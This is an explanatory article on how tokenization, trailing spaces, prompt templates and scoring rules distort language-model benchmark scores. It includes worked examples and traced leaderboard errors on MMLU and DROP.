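# How Tokenization and Answer Formatting Distort Language Model Benchmarks

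## How a benchmark turns a model's output into a score

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with known answers, plus a procedure for putting the questions to a model and turning its output into a score. The score is usually the percentage of questions the model gets right. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and leaderboards rank models by them. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) notes that people also use them to decide whether a model is fit for deployment or needs specific rules.

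To score a model on a benchmark, a team has to choose how to word the prompt, where to put a space, and which part of the output to count as the answer. Two teams that make these choices differently can publish different scores for the same model on the same questions.

Much of the research on this problem uses the same few multiple-choice benchmarks. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced ARC, which has 7,787 grade-school science questions. Of these, 2,590 form a harder "Challenge" set because two simple question-answering programs both got them wrong. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark of the same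 name, which asks for the most plausible of four endings to a short description. A language model wrote the three wrong endings.

### Tokens and the space before a word

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model uses each number to look up a vector (a list of learned values) and does all its computing on these vectors rather than on letters. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "dogs". One tokenizer may have a single token for the word, while another may cut it into "dog" and "s", so that the model has to put the plural together from two parts.

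Many current models, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-3.2, get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, an old compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted to language in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). The method starts with single characters. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats.

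Sennrich and colleagues supply a toy example with their code, in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The pair "e" and "s" occurs nine times, and no pair occurs more often, so the first merge creates "es". A "t" follows every "es", so the second merge creates "est", and the third attaches an end-of-word marker. The next two merges create "lo" and "low", which occur seven times each. After these five merges, "low" is a single symbol, while "lower" still consists of "low", "e", "r" and the end marker. Common strings therefore become whole tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. The designer sets only the number of merges, and the final vocabulary is the starting characters plus one new entry per merge.

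Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Of these, 100,000 come from OpenAI's tiktoken tokenizer, and Meta added the other 28,000 for languages other than English. An average token covers 3.94 characters of English text, up from 3.17 in Llama 2. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists vocabularies of 200,000 tokens for Llama 4 and 262,144 for Google's Gemma 3. Because vocabularies differ, the same sentence can be split in different places and into a different number of tokens for two models.

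Sennrich and colleagues did not let merges cross word boundaries, and most tokenizers still split text into word-like chunks before merging, which is why "New York", however common, usually cannot be one token. The split usually keeps each space at the front of the following word. Merging then produces separate tokens for " dog" with its space and "dog" without it, which is used in places such as the start of a line.

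Single letters also come in two versions, with and without a leading space. In Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423, as *Mind the Gap* (2025) shows. The token numbers don't indicate that both stand for the same letter, so the model has to learn the connection from its training text, and it does so only partly. The vectors for an option letter with and without the space have a similarity of about 0.6, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The similarity is about 0.2 for two different letters when one has the space and the other doesn't.

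### One question, step by step

*Mind the Gap* uses a chemistry question about the form in which silicon most commonly occurs in nature. The four options are metallic element, sulfide, fluoride and oxide. The benchmark stores the question, the list of options and an answer key, which here is D.

An evaluation harness, the software that runs benchmarks and computes scores, places the item into a prompt template, a fixed wording and layout that is the same for every question. With the usual MMLU template the result looks like this:

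```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about chemistry.

[question about silicon]
A. Metallic element
B. Sulfide
C. Fluoride
D. Oxide
Answer:
```

The harness normally inserts few-shot examples between the opening line and the silicon question. These are solved questions in the same layout, each with its correct letter after "Answer:". Hendrycks and colleagues set aside five for every subject. The examples show the model the task without further training, and make it likely to continue "Answer:" with a letter rather than an explanation.

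The tokenizer now turns the whole text into a sequence of numbers, from which the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. In an invented example, " D" gets 0.41, " B" 0.22, " A" 0.12 and " C" 0.09, with the remaining 0.16 spread over all the other tokens. The harness looks up the four letters, selects " D" because it has the highest probability, and records a 1 because D matches the key. It would have recorded a 0 if any other letter had the highest probability.

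The "D" in the list of options starts a line and is token 35, whereas a "D" that follows "Answer:" and a space is normally token 423. If a harness ends its prompt with a space after the colon and then looks up token 35, it is scoring a continuation that was rare in the model's training data. Harnesses differ in whether they score the letter with or without its leading space, and the choice measurably affects scores. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluations, puts a space before each letter in the list so that the same token appears in both places.

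The last step is to average the scores over all questions, which evaluators do in different ways. MMLU's official script averages over individual questions, so a subject with many questions counts for more. Some evaluators average within each of the 57 subjects, then across subjects. Biderman and colleagues report that this choice alone changes results by several percentage points.

### Three ways to read off the answer

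The walk-through used label scoring, in which the harness takes the option letter with the highest probability after the prompt as the model's answer. The harness ignores all other tokens, so every question gets an answer, but the scoring can be generous. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gives a made-up example in which the correct letter is more probable than the other three, but the most probable token overall is the word "Zygote". Label scoring gives the model full marks, although it would not have given a letter at all if left to write freely.

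Answer-string scoring uses the full text of each option. The harness appends "Metallic element" to the prompt, computes that answer's log-probability, does the same for the other three options, and takes the highest as the answer, often after correcting for length. Evaluators call this the "cloze" format when the prompt doesn't list the options. The model then processes each option without the others, so an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense. HellaSwag suits this format because its options are continuations of a text. Some harnesses combine the two designs by listing the options in the prompt but still scoring their full text.

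In generation scoring, the model writes a reply, and a rule or program then extracts the final answer from it. This answer extraction is often a search for a fixed pattern, such as "Answer:" followed by a letter. The search can miss the answer of a model that reasons correctly but ends with "so it must be the oxide". Newer benchmarks sometimes have the model submit its answer through a separate tool. For FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives a prompt that directs the model to submit through a dedicated tool rather than the Python tool it has for calculations. This removes the need to search the reply for an answer, but the model still has to use the correct tool to submit it.

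### Base models and chat models

Which method is practical depends on the kind of model. Training usually begins with the model learning to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since both are plausible continuations of a page that starts with a question. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on examples of requests and good replies.

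Biderman and colleagues recommend probability-based scoring for small and base models, which may give the right option a high probability well before they can write a usable reply. Evaluators can't use this method on many commercial models, because the companies that serve them disclose few or none of the probabilities. For those models, evaluators have to generate replies and extract the answers instead.

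Hugging Face's *Chat templates* stresses that an instruction-tuned chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. A chat template formats the conversation as that sequence, with special tokens that mark where each message begins and ends and who is speaking. Each model expects the layout it was trained on, which can differ even between two models tuned from the same base model. In an example from Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us*, the template for one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models also adds an empty, already closed reasoning section before the model writes anything.

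A benchmark's harness can send the bare question or wrap it in the chat template. It can also write the start of the model's reply. *Mind the Gap* does this with instruction-tuned models. The system message (a standing instruction at the top of the conversation) requires a single-letter answer, the user's message contains the question and options, and the reply already begins with "Answer:", so the model continues from there.

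### What counts as a measurement artifact

A measurement artifact is a rise or fall in score that comes from the test procedure while the model, the questions and the correct answers stay the same. Hugging Face ran MMLU on several models with the original code from the benchmark's creators, which uses label scoring, and with an early-2023 version of a popular harness, which scored each letter together with the text of its option. Switching from the original code to the harness lowered the score of Meta's LLaMA-65B from 63.6% to 48.8% and raised that of GPT-NeoX-20B, an older and weaker model, from 26.2% to 33.3%. Blind guessing would give 25%.

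An artifact is different from a real limit of the model. If a model has never learned that silicon occurs mostly as an oxide, it will do no better than guess under any layout. If the same model gets clearly more of the same questions right under another reasonable setup, that is evidence of an artifact. The distinction is less clear when a model knows the chemistry but will not produce a bare letter. That is a real limit for somebody building software that needs a letter, but an artifact for somebody who reads the score as a measure of chemistry knowledge. Biderman and colleagues point out that without the extraction code or the model's outputs, it is difficult to tell a wrongly formatted answer from a wrong one.

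Random sampling error is another matter again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that its makers could have asked. For an average score s on n independent right-or-wrong questions, the standard error is

√( s(1 − s) / n ).

A score of 60% on the 1,172 test questions of ARC's Challenge set has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.8 points. On MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions, the interval for the same score is only ±0.8 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this "data noise" from "prediction noise", the variation from a model sampling a different answer to the same question on each run. Adding questions reduces both, and averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction noise. Neither step removes an artifact,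 since a template that lowers a model's score by five points on a thousand questions will lower it about as much on ten thousand similar ones. Gu and colleagues use only 1,000 questions from most of the larger benchmarks, reasoning that variation from things like prompt formatting generally outweighs the precision they would gain from more.

When two setups use the same questions, the chance effect of which questions were chosen largely cancels out, so the error bar on a single score is the wrong measure for comparing them. *Mind the Gap* compares the number of questions a model gets right only under one setup with the number it gets right only under the other. This can reveal an artifact smaller than the error bar on either score.

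Finally, the answer key can be wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, such as a wrong key, an unclear question or more than one correct option. Among the virology questions its reviewers checked, the share was 57%. Newer and harder benchmarks contain errors too. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 more, which means 42% of the 350 problems had errors, according to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026). A wrong key is a fault in the test's content, so rewording the prompt or changing the scoring method will not fix it. Like an artifact, though, it can cause a capable model's correct answer to be marked wrong. In the Leipzig benchmark, another set of mathematics questions, four answers were corrected during the evaluation rounds, three of them to the answer that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had already given.

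## What the scoring formulas predict about token boundaries and answer length

Under label scoring, a harness reads four label probabilities from the model's output. Answer-string scoring requires the harness to compute each answer's score from the probabilities of its tokens, because a model gives probabilities only for single tokens and most answers consist of several. The score therefore depends on where the tokenizer splits the text.

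### The log-probability of an answer

Call the prompt x and the answer's tokens y₁ to yₘ. The probability of the answer is the probability of its first token after the prompt, times the probability of its second token after the prompt and the first token, and so on to the end. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

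Suppose a tokenizer splits " Metallic element" into " Metallic" and " element", and the model gives the first token a probability of 0.2 and the second, given the first, a probability of 0.5. The answer's probability is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and its log-probability is −1.61 − 0.69 = −2.30 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A log-probability is never above zero, and it is more negative for less probable answers.

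The calculation takes little compute. A language model predicts the next token at every position of its input, so the harness can append an answer to the prompt, run the model once and read off the probability of each answer token, as Biderman and colleagues describe. Scoring a question with four options therefore takes at most four runs.

The formula is ordinary probability theory, but problems arise from two assumptions behind its use in harnesses. The first is that the prompt's tokens followed by the answer's tokens form a sequence like those in the model's training text. The second is that the scores of short and long answers are comparable.

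### Why the end of the prompt matters

A harness usually tokenizes the prompt and the answer separately and joins the two lists. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, give the condition under which this matches the training text, where "encode" stands for the tokenizer:

encode(prompt) + encode(answer) = encode(prompt + answer)

The left side always has a token boundary where the prompt ends. The right side has one there only if the tokenizer splits the complete text at that point. The model was trained only on text that was tokenized as a whole, so when the two sides differ, the harness is scoring a token sequence that almost never appeared in training.

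*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) gives the smallest example. Imagine texts made only of the letters A and B, in which an A follows an A 70% of the time (the percentage is invented). The vocabulary has three tokens, "AA", "A" and "B", and the tokenizer merges two neighbouring As whenever it can, so the token "A" never comes before another A in the tokenized text. A model that learns this text perfectly will therefore assign a probability of 0 to an A after the token "A". If a user types the prompt "A" and asks for the next letter, the model will never produce an A, although it should do so with probability 0.7.

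Real models behave similarly. Xu and colleagues gave a Llama 3.2 model the prompt " natural language processin" and the continuation "g". Tokenized together, the text ends in the single token " processing". Tokenized separately, it ends in " process", "in" and "g". The model assigns the second sequence about 30 million times less probability, even though the characters are identical. In training, the word always appeared as one token, so the tokens " process" and "in" are strong evidence that the word is not "processing".

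An English benchmark prompt will rarely stop in the middle of a word, but it can easily end with a space, which causes the same problem. A space normally shares a token with the word after it, but a space at the end of a prompt becomes its own token. The answer then has to begin with the version of its first token without the space, which rarely appeared in that position in the training data.

*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) shows this with the 2019 model GPT-2 and the proverb "In the kingdom of the blind, the one-eyed man is king." When the prompt stops after the second "the", the model gives " one" a probability of 0.98. Adding a space to the end of the prompt lowers the probability of "one" to 0.0000005, and the most probable continuation then starts with "ills of the world".

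A prompt that ends in "Answer: " puts the option letters in the same position. The score may not fall, because a harness compares the options only with each other. If the stray space lowers the log-probability of all four letters by the same amount, the harness still selects the same letter. The selection changes only if the space lowers the leading letter's log-probability more than another letter's, and the difference is larger than the leading letter's original lead over that letter. The reductions may well be similar for letters, but there is less reason to expect this for full answers, which begin with different words, some common and some rare.

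Ending the prompt with a complete word and no space avoids the problem in English, but not where words aren't separated by spaces. Xu and colleagues measured how often the end of a word falls inside a token. In Chinese, this happened at 14% to 25% of word boundaries, depending on the tokenizer. In code, where they looked at punctuation marks instead of words, the share was above 50% for every tokenizer except Google's Gemma. One of their Python examples ends with an opening bracket, which the tokenizer would have joined to the letter after it. A benchmark template that ends with an opening bracket before the option letter could have the same problem.

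To measure the effect, Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the beginning of the repetition, cut off at the end of a word but inside a token. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B continued the Chinese sentences correctly 15% of the time, against 94% when the supplied text stopped at a token boundary. For code the figures were 5% and 88%. Larger models lost at least as much accuracy as smaller ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that larger models have learned their tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly, in which case the problem will persist as models improve.

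Chat models mostly avoid the token boundary problem because special tokens separate the user's message from the reply, and the tokenizer never merges text across them. The problem can return when a harness writes the start of the reply, because the model must then continue from wherever that text ends.

### Moving the space and token healing

The simplest remedy is to move any space at the end of the prompt to the beginning of each answer. Biderman and colleagues do this in the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which they maintain at the research group EleutherAI. The harness scores " D" after "Answer:" instead of "D" after "Answer: ". Their own task templates don't end with a space. Moving the space solves most of the problem in English, but it can't help where words aren't separated by spaces.

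Token healing is a more general fix for text that a model generates. The software tokenizes the prompt, removes the last token, and has the model generate a new one that must begin with the removed characters. In the proverb, the software removes the lone space, and the most probable token that begins with a space is " one". The model then continues as usual.

Token healing sometimes fails because it removes only one token. Vieira and colleagues give GPT-2 the prompt "Hello, worl", which its tokenizer splits into "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l". Token healing removes the "l", but the most probable token after " wor" that begins with "l" is "l" itself, so the model adds it back and writes "worlwide". To reach " world", the software would have had to remove two tokens, and it cannot determine that number in advance.

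Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, compared the methods on English text cut off at random points, using the small model OLMo2-1B. The model predicted the next character correctly 29% of the time without any repair, 72% with token healing, 76% with two tokens removed, and 82% with an exact method they developed. Removing four tokens was slightly worse than removing two. They also point out that removing tokens makes it hard to compute the probability of a particular next character. This limits its use in benchmarks, because answer-string scoring needs those probabilities.

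### Summing over all the ways to split a text

The formula for an answer's log-probability covers one sequence of tokens, but many sequences can usually produce the same characters. In an example from *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023), the vocabulary is "a", "b", "c", "ab", "ca" and "cab", so the word "cab" can be tokenized as "cab", "ca/b", "c/ab" or "c/a/b". The model gives each sequence some probability, and the probability of the word is the sum of all four. Evaluators usually count only the sequence that the tokenizer produces. Cao and Rimell argued in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) that they should use the sum.

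The exact sum over splits is hard to compute because the number of splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* that Llama 2's vocabulary allows more than 10²⁶⁷ splits of their abstract. They also prove that computing the exact sum is #P-hard, so no efficient method exists for the general case unless some widely held beliefs in computer science are wrong.

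The sum can still be estimated by sampling, as Chirkova and colleagues did for GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM. They drew 30 splits of each text, favoring those to which the model gave higher probability, and corrected for that preference in the average. Counting splits other than the tokenizer's own usually improved the models' prediction of the text by less than 0.5%. The largest gain was 2%, for GPT-2 on transcribed speeches. Geh and colleagues also found that the tokenizer's own split normally has nearly all the probability.

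Vieira and colleagues report a much larger gap than Chirkova and colleagues did. For a small Llama 3.2 model, counting other ways of splitting the text into tokens reduced the average number of bits needed to predict a byte from 0.76 to 0.64, or about 16%. They used newer models and a different method, but tested only the first 4,000 bytes of one collection of Wikipedia articles. That is too little text to show whether the difference comes from the models, the method or the articles.

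A small average error can hide large errors on single words, and an answer option can be a single word. On Wikipedia text, Chirkova and colleagues found that the tokenizer's usual split had more than 99.9% of the probability for 90% of the words. It had less than half for 0.7% of the words, mostly long technical terms such as "temnospondyls". Geh and colleagues found an extreme case, "Hypnopaturist", which the tokenizer splits into "Hyp", "nop", "atu" and "rist". This split has 0.04% of the word's total probability, while "Hyp", "no", "patu" and "rist" has 99.5%. A harness that scored this word as an answer would underestimate its log-probability by about 7.8 nats. A benchmark with many rare technical terms among its options is therefore more prone to this error than one written in everyday words.

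### Exact probabilities for characters

Summing over splits can also remove the boundary problem, because it doesn't require a token to end where the prompt ends. Vieira and colleagues add up the probabilities of all token sequences whose text begins with the prompt and whose last token reaches or passes the prompt's end. For "Hello, worl", one such sequence is "Hello", "," and " world". The probability that the next character is "d" is then the total for "Hello, world" divided by the total for "Hello, worl".

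With exact character probabilities, the log-probability of " D" after "Answer:" equals that of the space after "Answer:" plus that of "D" after "Answer: ". The space's log-probability is the same for every option, so moving the space from the prompt into the answers shifts all the scores equally and cannot change the ranking. Ordinary token-based scoring does not guarantee this.

The obstacle is again computing time. For GPT-2 and the eleven characters of "Hello, worl", the collection has 36,608 sequences, and it can grow exponentially with the prompt's length. Vieira and colleagues therefore keep only the K most probable groups of sequences at each step. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, their program processed about 36 bytes per second with K = 2 and 3 with K = 128. Raising K above 8 hardly reduced the error.

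Phan and colleagues shrink the problem by ignoring every sequence that the tokenizer would never produce, since a perfectly trained model would give those no probability. They search backwards from the end of the prompt. For each token that could overlap the end, the text before it can be split only the way the tokenizer would split it. They report an 18% improvement over ordinary tokenized prompts on programming tests where a model fills a gap in existing code and prompts often break off inside a token.

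Hayase and colleagues implement the same idea with less computation. They show that for byte-pair encoding, uncertainty about the split affects only a short stretch at the end of the prompt, and that the maximum length of this stretch depends on the tokenizer. Their program, ByteSampler, leaves the tokens before it unchanged and explores a small tree of possible endings. On 100-character excerpts, the model had to process an average of 0.72 tokens more than the 23.5 it would have processed anyway. The method of Phan and colleagues needed 2.09 extra tokens when it reused earlier computations and 49 when it didn't. Listing every sequence would have required about 10³⁰ tokens. When Xu and colleagues ran ByteSampler on their repetition task, Qwen3-32B got every item right in Chinese, German and code, while token healing reached 99%, 83% and 94%.

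That computational overhead is low enough that it is no longer a good reason to accept boundary errors in a model whose probabilities are available. However, ByteSampler leaves out the unusual token splits, so it fixes the boundary but would still underestimate the probability of a word like "Hypnopaturist".

### Correcting for the length of an answer

The second assumption was that scores of short and long answers are comparable. Each additional token adds a number that is zero or negative, so longer answers tend to have lower log-probabilities whether or not they are correct. Label scoring avoids this, because each option is a single letter. For full answers, Biderman and colleagues list four rules in use:

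- Raw scoring takes the log-probability as it is.
- Per-token scoring divides it by the number of tokens in the answer.
- Per-byte scoring divides it by the number of bytes. An ordinary English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. The EleutherAI harness reports this result as "acc_norm", next to the raw result "acc".
- Mutual-information scoring subtracts the log-probability that the answer has without the question, for instance after the bare word "Answer:". The difference shows how much more probable the question makes the answer.

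The scoring formulas can disagree, as in this invented example. Answer 1 has 2 tokens, 12 bytes and a log-probability of −4.0. Answer 2 has 5 tokens, 16 bytes and a log-probability of −6.0. Without the question, their log-probabilities are −5.0 and −9.0.

| Rule | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | −4.0 | −6.0 | Answer 1 |
| Per token | −2.0 | −1.2 | Answer 2 |
| Per byte | −0.333 | −0.375 | Answer 1 |
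| Mutual information | +1.0 | +3.0 | Answer 2 |

Suppose another model, with a different tokenizer, gives each answer the same total log-probability as the first model does but splits answer 2 into 2 tokens instead of 5. Answer 2's per-token score becomes −3.0, so per-token scoring selects answer 1. One of the two models therefore gets the question wrong only because of its vocabulary. The other three rules give the same result for both models.

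Per-token scoring also tends to favour answers that the tokenizer cuts into many pieces. In answer 2, the first token might contribute −5.6 and the other four −0.1 each, as when the first piece of a rare name makes the rest easy to guess. The four easy tokens barely change the total but raise the average. Per-byte scoring has a milder form of the same bias, since a predictable ending raises a long word's average per byte. It is still safer for comparing models, because the number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

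None of the four rules is correct in every case. Raw scoring measures the probability of one exact wording, so it suits options of similar length and style. Mutual-information scoring corrects for answers that are common phrases in any context, but it requires extra runs of the model and depends on the text the harness substitutes for the question. According to Biderman and colleagues, the developers of GPT-3 used raw scores for some tasks, per-token scores for others and mutual information for a few. A published score is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also names the scoring rule.

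The choice of scoring rule can affect some models more than others. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, had two models write four answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. They used the log-probabilities to choose one of the four, and a separate model judged whether it was true. Switching from raw to per-token scoring raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-2 from 48.2% to 52.8%, but GPT-3's accuracy was 67.2% under both rules.

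### Perplexity and bits per byte

Some evaluations have no questions at all and measure only how well a model predicts a text. The usual measure is perplexity. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, where the loss is the log-probability with its sign reversed:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × log P(text) )

Here N is the number of tokens. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally probable tokens, so lower is better. But N depends on the tokenizer, because a vocabulary with longer tokens splits the same text into fewer of them. Each token then carries more information and is harder to predict.

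Take an invented text of 1,000 bytes and two models with different tokenizers:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 200 |
| Average loss per token, in nats | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| Total loss, in nats | 500 | 480 |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Model 1 has the better perplexity, but model 2 predicts the text better. Its total loss is 20 nats lower, which means that it gives the complete text about 485 million times more probability. Bits per byte shows this correctly because it divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for both models:

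bits per byte = total loss in nats / (number of bytes × ln 2)

The choice of unit matters just as much within a single model. Hayase and colleagues measured a loss of 2.67 nats per token for OLMo2-1B on English text, and 0.60 nats per character when they used ByteSampler to predict one character at a time. These losses equal 0.85 and 0.87 bits per character, so the model predicts about equally well either way. When the model predicted single characters without repairing the token boundary, its loss was 6.94 bits per character.

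Comparisons in bits per byte can still be unfair. Texts are often too long for a model to process at once, and the EleutherAI harness splits those into separate chunks. The first tokens of each chunk are hard to predict because little or nothing precedes them. Biderman and colleagues note that this favours models that can process longer chunks. Longer tokens should help in the same way, since they fit more text into a chunk with the same number of tokens.

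### What the formulas leave open

The formulas show which changes of setup can alter a score, but the size of the effect depends on how close the options' scores are. Suppose a stray space lowers the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.5 nats more than that of its nearest rival. The model's answer changes from right to wrong only if the correct answer was ahead by less than 0.5 nats. On other questions, the space may lower the rival's log-probability more and turn a wrong answer into a right one. If 5% of the questions change from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, the score falls by only two points, although the space has altered the result on 8% of the questions. These percentages cannot be derived from theory for MMLU or HellaSwag, because they depend on the model and on how far apart its scores for the options are on each question.

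## Leaderboard errors that were traced to their cause

Some of the best-documented measurements of how much a test setup can change scores come from errors on a public leaderboard. Hugging Face started its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 to rank models that anyone can download. It ran every model through EleutherAI's harness, so all of them got the same questions, prompts and scoring code. Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201* describes the leaderboard as quickly becoming the de facto standard for such models. Between 2023 and 2025 the maintainers publicly explained three large scoring errors. In all three, the shared code lowered some models' scores far more than others'.

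### MMLU in 2023

The leaderboard at first ranked models by their average score on ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA. In 2023 Falcon-40B took first place, and its developer, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, announced that the model had beaten Meta's LLaMA models, including the 65-billion-parameter version. But users noticed that LLaMA's MMLU score on the leaderboard was far below the one in Meta's paper. According to Analytics India Magazine, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy questioned the ranking, and Yao Fu ran MMLU separately and found LLaMA ahead of Falcon.

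Hugging Face found three different programs in use for MMLU. Meta had adapted the original code from the benchmark's creators. Stanford had written its own version for HELM, a collection of evaluations. The leaderboard used the version in EleutherAI's harness as of January 2023. All three put five solved examples before the question and end the prompt with "Answer:", but they differ in other respects:

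| | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line naming the subject | Yes | Yes | No |
| Label before the question | None | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Label before the options | None | None | "Choices:" |
| What the program scores | Probability of each of the four letters | The text the model writes | Probability of each letter plus its option's full text |

Because the harness scored the full text of each option, the length of the options affected the scores. One question asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The correct option, A, has twelve words and D has eight, so A is at a disadvantage unless the harness corrects for length.

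Hugging Face ran all three programs on eight models (scores in percent):

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

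LLaMA-65B scored 48.8% on the harness and 63.7% on HELM. Hugging Face's post describes this 14.9-point gap as a 30% difference, which is relative to the harness score. The weakest models scored higher on the harness than under the original code. Falcon-7B, which was at the level of blind guessing under the original code, gained 9.6 points, and GPT-NeoX-20B gained 7.1. As a result, the gap between the best and worst of the eight models was 19 points on the harness, half the original 38. A weak model may be unable to connect a letter with its option but still assign a slightly higher probability to the text of the correct option than to the others. Testing that explanation requires controlled comparisons of scoring methods.

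With the harness, Falcon-40B scored 3.9 points higher on MMLU than LLaMA-65B and 7.0 higher than the smaller LLaMA-30B. With the original code, it scored 7.8 points lower than LLaMA-65B and 2.6 lower than LLaMA-30B. MMLU made up a quarter of the leaderboard's average, so switching to the original code would raise LLaMA-65B's average by 3.7 points and Falcon-40B's by only 0.8, erasing any overall Falcon lead of less than 2.9 points. TII had described the leaderboard correctly, but the MMLU part of its claim depended on which evaluation code was used.

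Hugging Face's comparison shows that the harness code caused the low scores, because the same models did much better with other code. It is less clear which part of the code was responsible. HELM also adds "Question:", yet its scores are within 2.4 points of the original's, so full-text scoring is the most likely cause. But the harness also left out the subject line and added "Choices:", which may also have mattered. In a forum post, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user instead attributed the low scores to a tokenization fault and estimated that a later version of the harness would raise LLaMA models' scores by about five points on average. A contributor then rewrote the harness's MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began running all the models again.

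In May 2024, Mai and Liang's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* tested 25 models with one nearly uniform setup and compared the results with the developers' published scores. All eight models available only through their companies' services scored 1.4 to 5.0 points lower than reported. Of the 17 downloadable models, only Mistral's first model differed by more than two points from its published score. Mai and Liang had to make an exception for Claude 3, which answered in full sentences until they added an instruction to reply with a single letter.

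### DROP

In late 2023 Hugging Face added a reading test called DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs). The model reads a passage and answers a question that may require counting or sorting facts from it. The harness then computes an F1 score from the words that the reply and the answer key have in common:

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

Here p is the share of the reply's words that are in the key, and r is the share of the key's words that are in the reply. A perfect match gives 1, which the leaderboard displayed as 100.

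Most models scored below 10. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so Hugging Face had expected DROP scores to rise with the leaderboard's average. Only a few models followed that pattern. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive* traces the problem to two faults, starting with a reply in which the model gives the correct answer, 10, and then continues with a blank line and a new passage:

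`10\n\nPassage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360`

Each `\n` stands for a line break. Before comparing the reply with the key, the program normalizes both, which means that it removes differences in writing that shouldn't matter:

1. It splits the text at spaces, hyphens and vertical bars. A line break isn't on that list, so `10\n\nPassage:` stays in one piece.
2. It deletes punctuation, which removes the colon.
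3. It rewrites every piece that is a number as a decimal. The key "10" becomes "10.0", and "2011" in the reply becomes "2011.0". The piece `10\n\nPassage` contains letters, so the program leaves it alone.
4. It deletes articles such as "the" and replaces the remaining line breaks with spaces. The "10" now stands by itself, but the program has already finished converting numbers.

The reply becomes "10 passage 2011.0 census recorded population of 1001360.0", and the answer key becomes "10.0". They share no words, so the correct answer gets an F1 score of 0.

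Even with the number correctly converted to "10.0", only one of the reply's eight words would match the key, giving p = 1/8, r = 1 and an F1 of just 0.22. The other seven words were there because the harness cut off a model's reply at the first full stop. A model that had learned the layout of the few-shot examples wrote the answer, left a blank line and began inventing the next passage, stopping only at the end of that passage's first sentence. Better models often scored lower because they copied the layout more faithfully.

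The full stop also cut off every decimal answer, so 12.25 became 12. Hugging Face's partners at Zeno examined the replies of five models in detail and found that none got any decimal answer right.

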